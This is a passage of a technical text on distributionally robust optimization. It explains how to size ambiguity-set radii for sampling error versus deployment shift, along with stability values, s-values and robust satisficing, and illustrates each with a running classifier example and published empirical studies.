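*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) keeps a forecasting model fixed and corrects its predicted distributions. For each held-out outcome, the method records the probability the model gave to values at or below that outcome. If the model is right, these probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Departures from uniformity show where the model puts too much or too little probability, and the method uses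 them to move and reshape the ball.

Their radius is the range of the outcome multiplied by the sum of two errors, one from estimating the correction and one from using $m$ simulated scenarios. The simulation error is $\sqrt{\ln(4/\alpha)/2m}$. For power outages capped at 48 hours, it adds 0.7 hours to the radius at 95% confidence with 10,000 scenarios. Both errors vanish with enough data and computation. The theorem assumes a single bounded outcome with a continuous distribution, and independent calibration cases from the same population as the new case. The method can therefore correct a shift between the training and calibration data, but not a shift that occurs after calibration.

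Zhou and colleagues also identify a case where the radius can't shrink to zero even without a shift. If an analyst fits a normal distribution to heavy-tailed data, the fit settles on the wrong distribution as data accumulate, so a ball around it must stay large enough to reach $P$.

*Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces loose theoretical constants with simulation. This requires $P$ to belong to a known parametric family, because the procedure draws many distributions from that family, and many artificial samples from each, to find how large the radius must be.

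*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains the radius to match a high quantile of forecast error under current conditions, then tunes it to improve decisions. This error is the standardized distance between one outcome and its forecast, not a distance between distributions. If the outcome is normally distributed and the forecast has the correct mean and standard deviation, the 95% quantile of the error is 1.96 regardless of how much data is available.

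### How to tell which kind of radius a paper uses

For the running classifier, a chi-square radius of 0.00027 covers sampling error. Raising the error rate from 2% to 5% takes a divergence of about 0.046, as computed earlier, which is about 170 times that radius. The worst-case increase in error grows with the square root of the radius, so the increase is only about 13 times as large, at 3 percentage points compared with 0.23.

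With a million test cases, the sampling radius would fall to 0.0000027, while the divergence needed to reach 5% error would still be about 0.046. By the same formula, a test with 59 cases would need a radius of 0.046 to cover sampling error. This much larger ball would give no more assurance about deployment, because sampling error would account for the whole radius.

The first thing to check in a paper is whether the radius depends on the sample size $n$. The radii in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in Lam, and in Gao all go to zero as $n$ grows. Gao contrasts these with the fixed radii in work motivated by distribution shift, including that of Sinha and colleagues. Cauchois and colleagues likewise used the same radius for tabular datasets of different sizes.

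Whether a radius is for sampling error or for shift depends on what the paper's theorem bounds. The radius is for sampling error if the theorem bounds the expected loss under the distribution that generated the sample, and for shift if it bounds the loss under every $Q$ within a stated distance of that distribution. A radius that stays fixed as the sample grows does not prove that a paper addresses shift, since a wrong model or the spread of single outcomes can also keep a radius from shrinking.

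A radius chosen by cross-validation has no formula to inspect, so the reader has to find out where the validation cases came from. If they were held out from the same sample as the training data, the radius reflects sampling error. If they came from a later year or another hospital, it also reflects the shift from the training data to those cases, and the next shift may be larger.

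## Radii sized for deployment shift

A radius for deployment shift must be large enough that the ball around $P$ contains $Q$, however much data the owner has from $P$. The running classifier fails its 5% requirement at a chi-square divergence of 0.046, so its owner needs to know whether $Q$ could be that far from $P$. Every method for judging this assumes that the future shift resembles something the analyst already knows about.

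### The price of a wrong radius

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, work out what happens if the radius doesn't match the shift. They study a decision that minimizes the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball around a sample from $P$, and then measure its excess loss under $Q$. This is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any available decision could achieve there. If the loss is bounded and has Lipschitz constant $L$, then with high probability

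$$\text{excess loss}\ \le\ L\max\{W(P,Q)-r,\,0\}+\Lambda_r+(J_P-J_Q)+\text{sampling error},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $r$ the radius.

The first term is the uncovered shift, the part of the distance to $Q$ that lies outside the ball. The second, $\Lambda_r$, is the penalty for robustness, equal to the largest increase in expected loss that a shift within the ball can cause for the decision that is best under $P$. $J_P$ and $J_Q$ are the lowest achievable losses under $P$ and $Q$, and they do not depend on the radius. The sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension.

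Earlier bounds for robust training only got worse as the radius grew, so they didn't justify a large one. In this bound, increasing the radius reduces the uncovered shift term by $L$ times the increase until the ball reaches $Q$. The robustness penalty rises by at most the same amount, so the bound is lowest when the radius equals the true size of the shift.

The same reasoning extends a certificate for a fixed model beyond its radius. In an earlier example, a Lipschitz constant of 3 and a radius of 0.003 gave a bound of 0.029 on the expected loss. If the true shift is 0.005, it exceeds the radius by 0.002, which raises the bound by $3\times0.002=0.006$ to 0.035.

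The result doesn't prove that robust training helps. If $\Lambda_r$ rises at the full rate $L$, the first two terms add up to $L\,W(P,Q)$ at every radius up to the true shift, which is the same as the shift term for ordinary training. This happens in a worked example by Li and colleagues, where robust and ordinary training produce the same decision at every radius below 1.

They also compare the value of knowing a shift's size with the value of knowing its direction, using a second method called robust satisficing, in which the analyst names an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The method picks the decision whose expected loss exceeds that level by at most $k$ times the distance from the sample, with $k$ as small as possible. Its bound replaces the uncovered shift with the term $k\,W(P,Q)$.

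If the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction, a ball of that size covers every possible shift, and robust optimization has the better bound. Suppose instead that a planner knows demand will rise but has to guess by how much. A ball still guards against changes in every other direction, which loosens its bound. Satisficing has the better bound if the guess is low enough, at most $1-k/L$ times the true distance. When $k$ is half of $L$, that means at most half the true distance. If the guess is accurate or too high, either method may have the better bound.

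These are comparisons of upper bounds, but simulated inventory problems gave similar results. In one of them, satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and the planner had badly underestimated the rise in demand. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it cost more once the planner overestimated the rise.

### Variation within the current data

Cauchois and colleagues estimate a radius by searching the calibration data for groups on which the model does badly. They reason that future data may differ from the current data as much as parts of the current data differ from the whole. The analyst chooses $\delta$, the smallest share of the data that counts as a group.

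Their first algorithm draws many random directions in the space of input features, 5,000 in one simulation. Each direction defines a weighted sum of the features, and the cases whose sum lies between two values form a slab. For each direction, the algorithm finds the slab with the lowest coverage among those that hold at least a share $\delta$ of the cases. It raises the score threshold until that slab reaches the target coverage in most directions, such as 95%. It then finds the radius at which the robust quantile rule gives the same threshold.

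The second algorithm estimates a single bad direction, one in which scores tend to rise, by regressing the scores on the features with half of the calibration data. It then uses the other half to set a threshold that protects the worst slab in that direction. This is faster, but it protects against other directions only if one direction is the worst at every threshold and the regression finds it. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this works under strong conditions, such as normally distributed inputs with noise that grows along one direction, but elsewhere the method is a heuristic.

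The choice of $\delta$ can decide whether a classifier meets its requirement. The running classifier has an 11% error rate on the hard tenth of cases and 1% on the rest. Suppose one feature separates the hard cases from the easy ones. With $\delta=10\%$, the worst group consists of the hard cases alone, and a chi-square ball that allows an 11% error rate has radius 0.41. With $\delta=1/3$, the value in the simulation, the worst group must also include easy cases, so its error rate falls to 4% and the radius to 0.02. The classifier meets the 5% requirement if $\delta$ is at least 25% but not if it is smaller, and the owner can't determine from the data which $\delta$ to use.

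The groups also differ only in their inputs, so they represent covariate shifts. A ball with the estimated radius covers conditional shifts of the same size too, but the search gives no reason to expect a conditional shift to stay within it.

### Re-collected images

In 2020 Cauchois and colleagues tested these estimates on unintended shifts. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Published models still lost 3% to 15% of their accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and more than 11% on the new ImageNet images.

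Cauchois and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on 70% of the original images and calibrated prediction sets on the other 30%. On the new images, ordinary conformal sets covered the true label 88% of the time for CIFAR-10 instead of 95%, and 80% of the time for ImageNet instead of 90%.

By the two-coin argument, each drop implies a minimum chi-square divergence between the old and new score distributions:

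$$\frac{(0.95-0.88)^2}{0.95\times0.05}\approx0.10,\qquad \frac{(0.90-0.80)^2}{0.90\times0.10}\approx0.11 .$$

Both values are more than twice the 0.046 at which the running example fails. The classifier's worst-case error rate over a chi-square ball that included shifts of these sizes would be 6.5% or 6.7%. Its actual error rate might rise much less, because a shift that hurts one model can leave another unaffected. But an owner who expects shifts this large can't certify a 5% error rate with a chi-square ball. These shifts arose even though the people collecting the images were trying to avoid any change.

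The robust sets had higher coverage than the ordinary ones in these tests and weren't much larger. This was true for both algorithms and for a variant of the second that uses a classifier instead of a regression. Cauchois and colleagues call this agreement notable because the new images are unlikely to have shifted in the ways the algorithms assume.

### Past sites and years

An owner with records from several hospitals or years can measure each one's divergence from $P$. Suppose the owner has done this for 19 past sites and the new site is exchangeable with them. By the rank argument from conformal prediction, the new site has the largest divergence of the 20 with probability 1/20, ignoring ties. The largest past divergence is therefore a large enough radius with 95% probability, assuming no measurement error.

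If the records include labels, the owner can apply the same argument directly to the classifier's error rates at the past sites. This avoids the worst-case calculation and usually gives a tighter limit. Either way, the owner has to assume that the new site is no more unusual than the old ones.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied differences between sites in two projects where psychology laboratories repeated the same experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites testing 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they used one site's results to build a 95% prediction interval for the other's estimate. Intervals that ignored shift contained the second estimate too rarely, even in a project that had invited only laboratories where the organizers expected the original finding to hold. Adjusting for participants' age, gender, education and other recorded traits didn't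 fix this and sometimes reduced coverage further, so conditional shift mattered even between laboratories that followed the same protocol.

They then measured both kinds of shift in standard deviations. For the covariate measure, they divided the difference between the two sites' averages on each trait by that trait's standard deviation, then took the root mean square across traits. For the conditional measure, they took the difference in the estimated effect that remained after adjusting for those traits and divided it by the standard deviation of the part the traits don't explain. The covariate measure was usually larger.

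This suggests allowing for a conditional shift as large as the observed covariate shift, a rule that needs no labels from deployment. Intervals built this way reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals from a KL ball with a radius calibrated on data also reached 95% coverage but were much wider. When Jin and colleagues had results for other hypotheses at the same sites, they could estimate the usual ratio of conditional to covariate shift instead of assuming a limit of 1.

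For the classifier in the running example, the loss has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the deployment inputs have shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, and reweighting the test cases to match them leaves the estimated error rate at 2%, the rule allows up to 1.4 extra percentage points. The resulting 3.4% equals the worst-case error rate at a chi-square radius of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The 5% limit corresponds to a shift of about 0.21 standard deviations.

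Jin and colleagues limit their finding to settings like these projects, where people try to keep conditions the same. It may not hold if one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people. The rule would also fail for the new disease strain in the earlier example, because the scans look the same.

### Many small random changes

The link between the two kinds of shift has a possible explanation. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, model a shift as the sum of many small accidents. Divide the possible cases into $m$ equally probable pieces, multiply the probability of each piece by an independent random weight $W$ (here a number, not a distance), and rescale so that the total is 1. If $m$ is large, the average of any chosen quantity $\phi$ moves by a roughly normal amount with standard deviation

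$$\delta\,\mathrm{sd}_P(\phi),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m\,(E[W])^2}.$$

This $\delta$ measures the strength of the shift and is unrelated to the group size above. Because it is the same for every quantity, the analyst can estimate it from the inputs and apply it to the error rate. If the estimate is $\delta=0.1$, the classifier's deployment error rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points around 2%. The one-sided 95% limit is then about 4.3%, ignoring uncertainty in the 2% and in $\delta$.

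A worst-case ball allows a much larger change in the error rate for the same shift. With 1,000 pieces and weights whose standard deviation equals their mean, $\delta$ is about 0.032, and the error rate typically moves by only 0.44 points. But the chi-square divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is about 1, and a ball of that radius allows an error rate of 16%. The effects of random weights mostly cancel out, while an adversary limited to the same divergence would put all of the extra weight on errors. This probably explains much of the width of the worst-case intervals in the replication data.

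*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) notes that facts about the target population can also be used to estimate $\delta$. For example, an analyst who knows the population's average age can compare it with the sample average. One such fact gives only a rough estimate, so the analyst would want many. In the simulations of *Calibrated inference* (2022), intervals that allowed for random shift had much better coverage than ordinary ones, especially with a large sample and few pieces. Ordinary intervals are narrow in that case because sampling error is small, but they ignore the shift that remains.

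The model assumes that the shift favours no particular direction. Jeong and Rothenhäusler suggest checking this by comparing many quantities between two datasets and seeing whether the standardized differences follow a normal curve. They did so for 1,000 measurements of pairs of genes in several human tissues. A shift with a single cause, such as a new scanner, could fail this test. However, the check can use only quantities observed in both datasets, so it would miss a change that affects only the labels.

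They also used the model to combine data sources for predicting incomes in other US states. They started with training data from California and then added data from Puerto Rico. Their method weighted each source by how well its mix of occupations matched the target state. Its error stayed low as the Puerto Rican data grew, while equal weights and case-by-case reweighting both did worse.

### Shifts too small to detect

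The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use statistical detectability to decide how far a model might be from the truth. They imagine a likelihood-ratio test between the analyst's model and the worst-case alternative, using as many observations as the analyst has. The detection error probability is the average of two error rates, the rate of choosing the alternative when the model is right and the rate of choosing the model when the alternative is right. The analyst widens the set of alternatives until this probability falls to a chosen level, such as 10% or 20%. The analyst would probably have already detected alternatives beyond that point in the data.

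A test that uses only whether each answer is right has a detection error probability of about 20% when distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 5% one with 100 cases. The probability falls to about 12% with 200 cases and below 1% with 1,000. By this standard, the 10,000 held-out cases would rule out a 5% error rate.

That conclusion applies only to the distribution that produced the cases. The method assumes that any shift is already present in the data, so its radius, like those for sampling error, can't bound a later change. The method is more useful once deployment has begun, but an owner who has checked 100 labelled deployment cases and seen nothing unusual still can't rule out a 5% error rate.

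### Expert judgment

Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary, unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They assume that partial facts about deployment are available as ranges for averages. For instance, a doctor may know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45, although the patients in a study were older. Sutter and colleagues then take $Q$ to be the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from $P$ that is consistent with these facts. They still use a KL ball, but only to cover sampling error in their estimate of this $Q$.

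Suppose an expert expects hard cases to make up between 20% and 30% of deployment, compared with 10% now. The distribution closest to $P$ within that range has 20% hard cases, a KL divergence of 0.044 from $P$ and an error rate of 3%. A KL ball of radius 0.044 around $P$ includes distributions with error rates as high as 7.4%. The 3% figure depends on the assumption that nothing changes beyond what the expert's facts require. If hard cases make up 30% of deployment, the top of the expert's range, the error rate is 4%.

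An expert could instead name a radius directly, but it is hard to judge how large a shift a given divergence represents. *TAFFY* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, calls a KL divergence of 0.1 a mild shift and gives the example of two equally common labels whose split changes to about 72/28. At that radius, the worst-case error of the running example's classifier is 10.9%, and it already reaches the 5% limit at a KL radius of 0.016. An expert who expects only a mild shift may therefore name a radius too large for the classifier to be certified.

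### Measured shifts and robust training

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured shifts between places and years in five tabular datasets. They compared the accuracy of XGBoost, a tree-based model, before and after each shift. They also estimated how much of the drop in accuracy came from conditional shift by comparing performance on inputs common to both settings.

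The table shows seven of their natural shifts. The last column gives the smallest chi-square divergence that could explain each drop. For an accuracy drop $d$ (as a proportion) and an initial error rate $p$, this is $d^2/(p(1-p))$, which is at least $4d^2$ for any $p$. The first row uses the reported accuracies of 81.7% and 71.4%, and the others use the lower bound $4d^2$.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Due to conditional shift | Chi-square divergence, at least |
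|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.071 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.039 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.028 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.104 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.109 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.187 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.016 |

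Four of the seven exceed 0.046 even on these minimum figures. The benchmark concentrates on cases where accuracy fell a lot, so these shifts aren't typical. Conditional shift caused over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because tables often leave out features that affect the outcome. They expect less conditional shift in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to predict the label.

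Covariate shift was usually larger in the replication studies, but Jin and colleagues measured how far the inputs moved, whether or not this affected the outcome, while Liu and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy. A large change in irrelevant features counts fully in the first measure but hardly at all in the second.

In the 2023 tests of 22 methods, the results of distributionally robust training depended heavily on its settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. In the expanded version of the study, released in August 2025 with 45 methods and 172 pairs of distributions, robust training did no better than ordinary training. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or the radius.

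Liu and colleagues had more success when they identified what had changed. Adding English proficiency to the income data as a feature cut the performance drop between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. The smallest chi-square divergence that could explain the drop fell from 0.071 to 0.003. The two populations were as different as before, but the model's errors depended much less on the difference.

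## The smallest shift that breaks a guarantee

The calculations so far take a radius and give a worst-case loss. The owner can instead fix the largest tolerable loss and solve for the smallest shift that reaches it. If that shift is larger than any plausible one, the owner doesn't need to choose an exact radius.

### The stability value and its dual

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, measure this smallest shift in KL divergence. For a loss limit $y$ above the expected loss under $P$, the stability value is

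$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P): E_Q[\ell]\ge y\}.$$

As with the worst-case risk, the search over distributions reduces to a search over one number. For any $\lambda\ge0$, let $Q_\lambda$ be the exponential tilt of $P$, which multiplies the probability of each case by $e^{\lambda\ell}/E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ and so favours cases with high losses. Splitting the logarithm of $dQ/dP$ into two parts gives

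$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\lambda)+\lambda E_Q[\ell]-\ln E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}].$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and $E_Q[\ell]$ is at least $y$ for every $Q$ that reaches the limit. Every such $Q$ is therefore at least $\lambda y-\ln E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ away from $P$, and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives

$$I_y(P)=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda y-\ln E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]\}.$$

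The two sides are equal because the tilt whose expected loss equals $y$ makes the first term zero. That tilt is the smallest shift that breaks the guarantee.

In the running example, the tilt reaches a 5% error rate at $\lambda\approx0.947$. The stability value is $0.947\times0.05-\ln(0.98+0.02e^{0.947})\approx0.0163$ nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. A rough guess of $\lambda=1$ gives 0.0162, which is a valid lower bound on the stability value.

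By the two-coin argument, this tilt to a 5% error rate is also a smallest shift under every other f-divergence, so the table gives the size of the same shift in four units. The values in the last column start from the exact binomial limit of 2.25% and hold with 95% confidence over the draw of the test cases.

| Measure | Smallest shift to 5%, from 2% | Smallest shift to 5%, from 2.25% |
|---|---|---|
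| KL, in nats | 0.0163 | 0.0128 |
| Chi-square | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Total variation | 0.03 | 0.0275 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.059 | 0.053 |

The value in nats also bounds the chance of seeing an error rate of at least 5% without any shift. If $m$ cases come from $P$ itself, that chance is at most $e^{-0.0163m}$, which is about 20% for 100 cases and less than one in ten million for 1,000. This bound does not measure how likely a shift is.

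### Two classifiers with the same error rate

Suppose only covariate shift can occur. One classifier has a 2% chance of error at every input, perhaps because 2% of labels are random mistakes. Another is always wrong on a set of inputs that has 2% probability under $P$, and always right elsewhere.

Under covariate shift, the adversary can reweight inputs but can't choose which cases at a given input are errors. The dual therefore replaces the loss with the conditional risk $r(x)$, the expected loss at input $x$. For the first classifier, $r(x)$ is 0.02 everywhere, so the expression to maximize is $0.05\lambda-0.02\lambda=0.03\lambda$. This grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, so the stability value is infinite and no covariate shift can break the guarantee. For the second classifier, $r(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so the calculation is the same as before and the guarantee breaks at 0.0163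 nats.

With a ball on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, both classifiers get the same value, 0.0163, because it depends only on the error rate. The infinite value holds only under covariate shift. If the share of mistaken labels rises to 5%, the first classifier fails without any change in the inputs.

Most classifiers fall between these extremes. In the earlier example with 1% errors on easy cases and 11% on hard ones, the error rate reaches 5% when the share of hard cases rises from 10% to 40%. If only that mix can change, the stability value is 0.31 nats, 19 times the joint value.

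Namkoong and colleagues tested a restricted value of this kind on a US health survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict from 396 features whether a low-income person had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They allowed shifts only in a few core variables, such as health status, employment and home visits by health workers, and estimated the conditional risk with another model. The limit was an error rate of 44%, about three times the lowest test error. The joint values in the table come from applying the two-coin formula to the test errors.

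| Model | Test error | Joint value, nats | Core variables only, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.9% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

The joint values rank the models in the same order as the test errors, with LightGBM first, while the restricted values rank it last. On data from later years, LightGBM's performance fell substantially and the other two models held up. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed. The restricted values were therefore right to rank it last, but the sizes of the gaps between them were misleading. Logistic regression and the random forest did about equally well in later years although their restricted values differed by 0.26 nats, while those of the random forest and LightGBM differed by only 0.07.

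### Unbounded costs and severe limits

In their other study, Namkoong and colleagues compared rules for deciding which job a single server should handle next. The jobs were of three types, and the cost of each job grew with the square of its time in the system. They simulated each rule 100,000 times and set the limit at about twice the lowest average cost achieved by any rule.

| Rule | Average cost | Stability value, nats |
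|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, trained on the simulator | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Index rule from queueing theory | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| First in, first out | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The index rule cost 2% more than the neural network on average but was slightly more stable, and this advantage grew at higher limits. The index rule also did better than the network under five simulated shifts, including a sudden jump in arrivals and a gradual slowdown in service.

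When costs have no upper bound, the stability value is hard to estimate. The obvious estimator replaces $E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ in the dual with its sample average. A higher limit requires a larger $\lambda$, so a few of the largest costs dominate the average. If the limit is higher than every cost in the sample, the estimate is infinite, even if a small shift from $P$ would raise the expected cost to the limit.

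Namkoong and colleagues work out the best possible accuracy for costs whose tails shrink roughly like $e^{-\sigma t}$. The minimax error, meaning the error of the best estimator on the hardest distribution in the class, is of order

$$n^{-\min\{1/2,\ \alpha/(\sigma y)\}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is a number between ½ and 1 that describes the shape of the tail. While $\sigma y$ is below $2\alpha$, the error falls at the usual rate and halving it takes four times as much data. Beyond that point $e^{\lambda\ell}$ can have infinite variance. Doubling the limit from $2\alpha/\sigma$ to $4\alpha/\sigma$ raises the requirement to 16 times as much data. The obvious estimator achieves this rate, and no other can beat it, because two distributions may differ only at costs so high that a sample rarely contains any, yet have different stability values. If the analyst doesn't know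 $\sigma$ either, the error may shrink no faster than $1/\ln n$.

For 0-1 loss, an exact binomial limit avoids the problem. A classifier with no errors in 100 cases has an infinite estimated stability value, but its true error rate could be as high as 2.95%, so the owner can certify a value of only 0.006 nats at 95% confidence.

### When cases can also move

A KL-based stability value doesn't account for shifts to cases that never occur under $P$. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary move cases as well as reweight them. Moving a case adds $\theta_1$ times the squared distance to the size of the shift, reweighting adds $\theta_2$ times a divergence such as KL, and the stability measure is the size of the smallest shift that reaches the loss limit. If the divergence is KL, $\theta_1$ is infinite and $\theta_2$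 is 1, this measure equals the KL-based stability value.

Suppose that in the running example, 3% of cases are classified correctly but lie 0.1 units from the decision boundary, and the other correct cases lie far away. With both penalty coefficients set to 2, reweighting alone reaches 5% error at a penalty of $2\times0.0163\approx0.033$. Moving the nearby cases across the boundary reaches the same error at a penalty of only $2\times0.03\times0.1^2=0.0006$. The analyst has to choose how heavily to penalize each kind of shift relative to the other, and that choice can decide which model appears more stable.

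### The sign of an estimate

Scientific results often depend on a sign, such as whether a treatment helps or harms. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how far a distribution must shift before an estimated quantity $\theta$ reaches zero:

$$s(\theta,P)=\sup_Q\{e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}:\theta(Q)=0\}.$$

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift could change the sign, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting can. For the mean of a variable $Z$, the s-value is $\inf_\lambda E_P[e^{\lambda Z}]$. If $Z$ is the loss minus the 5% limit, this is $e^{-0.0163}\approx0.984$ for the classifier in the running example. If $Z$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the s-value is $e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$. More data makes a p-value smaller when the mean isn't zero, but it doesn't change the true s-value.

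The variable-specific version of the s-value lets only the distribution of a chosen variable $E$ change and replaces $Z$ with its average given $E$. Gupta and Rothenhäusler compare this version with the general one on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same regression slope, 0.5, and the same p-value, 0.002. The first dataset is a noisy straight line. Its general s-value is 0.465, but its s-value for shifts in the input alone is 0, because the line has the same slope everywhere. The second dataset is a curve that rises and then bends down. Both of its s-values are 0.63, because a shift towards high inputs is enough to flatten the fitted line.

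Both values are 0 for the fourth dataset, whose slope depends entirely on one point far from the rest. Reweighting can't reverse this slope, but correcting a mistake in that one point could, so the s-value doesn't protect against bad records.

They also studied an American job programme that randomly assigned 722 people to training or a control group. The estimated effect on yearly earnings was \$820, with a standard deviation of \$492. A shift in age, education or previous earnings alone could reverse the sign. The sign did reverse between two existing subgroups, with an effect of about \$1,640 among 445 participants and −\$850 among the rest. Reweighting the data to match the test group's average age, education and previous earnings brought the estimate closer to the effect in that group. An analyst can thus use variable-specific values to decide which facts about a new population to collect.

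### A target instead of a radius

The stability value gives the distance at which the loss crosses a limit, but not how fast it rises afterwards. Robust satisficing, the alternative to a fixed radius mentioned earlier, controls that rate. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta,\ k\ge0} k\quad\text{such that}\quad E_Q[\ell_\theta]\le\tau+k\,d(Q,\hat P_n)\ \text{ for every } Q.$$

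Here $\tau$ is the target loss, and the smallest workable $k$ is called the fragility. A fixed radius limits the loss only for distributions inside a ball. Satisficing limits the loss at every distance, but in exchange it allows the loss to exceed the target somewhat close to the sample.

The classifier in the running example is already fixed, so we only need to find $k$. In the earlier example with evenly spaced cases, its worst-case error at Wasserstein radius $\rho$ was $0.02+\sqrt{0.3\rho}$. With a target of 5%, the smallest $k$ that keeps the error rate at or below $5\%+k\rho$ at every radius is 2.5. At the tolerable radius of 0.003, this bound is 5.75%, although the true worst case is 5%. The bound equals the worst-case error only at a radius of 0.012, where both are 8%.

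That point of contact links the two methods. In *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, Wang, Ran and colleagues show how to convert a radius into a target that yields the same decision. The target is the worst-case loss minus the radius times its multiplier. At a radius of 0.003, the worst-case loss was 5% and the multiplier was 5, so the matching target is $5\%-1.5\%=3.5\%$. An owner who sets the target at 5% has in effect chosen a radius of 0.012, four times the 0.003 that the classifier can tolerate. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) prove a similar correspondence when conformal scores measure the distance from a forecast, and show that $k$ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the matching radius.

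The methods can still lead to different choices. Long and colleagues describe a stock problem, worked here for ten shops. Each shop may need up to 10 units, the forecast is zero, and a unit costs 1 in advance or 2 in an emergency. A planner who guards against any total demand up to 40 will order nothing, because one unit for every shop would cost 10 but save only 8 if four shops needed 10 units each. A planner with a target cost of 20 will order two units for every shop, which saves money when demand is widespread.

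Neither satisficing nor fixing the radius is always better. In *From Optimization to Satisficing*, Ma, Lu and Long (2026) simulated a seller who doesn't know what buyers will pay. Satisficing earned more when most buyers placed a low value on the product or when plentiful data kept the ambiguity small, and a fixed radius earned more otherwise. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) gives another option, which is to cap the cost and choose the decision that tolerates the largest radius.

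### Choosing a limit and judging the answer

Namkoong and colleagues argue that people usually can't reason about the size of a distribution shift but can say how much loss they would accept. Long and colleagues make the same case for targets, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) repeats it for stability measures. They are right that acceptable loss is the easier input to supply, as in the running example, which came with a 5% limit but no radius.

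The output, however, is a distance. The worst-case error stays below 5% exactly when the radius is below the stability value, so an owner with a particular radius in mind reaches the same verdict on the classifier whether they start from the radius or from the error limit. Starting from the limit lets the owner judge shift after the calculation, which is easier because they only have to decide whether plausible shifts are larger or smaller than one number. If that number is far from any plausible shift, a rough idea of the shift is enough.

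The running example is harder. The re-collected image test sets implied shifts more than twice as large as the classifier tolerates, but an owner who relies on that comparison needs the same evidence as one who chooses a radius.

Such evidence is still needed even with a general cut-off. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from experience, treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which corresponds to a KL divergence below 0.51 nats. By this standard, a classifier with 2% error would count as stable only if its owner could accept an error rate of about 28%. If the owner's limit were 5%, a classifier would need an error rate below one in a million to count as stable. They add that a cut-off should generally depend on the shift expected between settings.

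Some evidence suggests that a target is easier to tune than a radius. In a regression simulation in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024), setting the radius up to 15% away from its best value could raise test error to 0.30, while setting the target equally far off could raise it only to 0.125. However, the best values were found using results on the shifted data, which an owner doesn't have before deployment.

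Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss a challenge to robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy. The rule is meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, but it may seem sensible only because people quietly assume some. An owner who calls 0.0163 nats "large enough" may also be assuming that larger shifts are improbable. Namkoong and colleagues compare their method to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which was convincing because researchers could judge how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link away.

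## Sensitivity parameters from causal inference as tolerance measures

Long before the stability value existed, epidemiologists were calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. People aren't assigned at random to smoke or to take a drug, so those who do may differ from those who don't in ways nobody recorded. A classifier's owner has the same problem when the cases with known outcomes differ from the rest in unrecorded ways.

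### Cornfield's argument

In 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that genes might make some people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered this kind of objection with a calculation.

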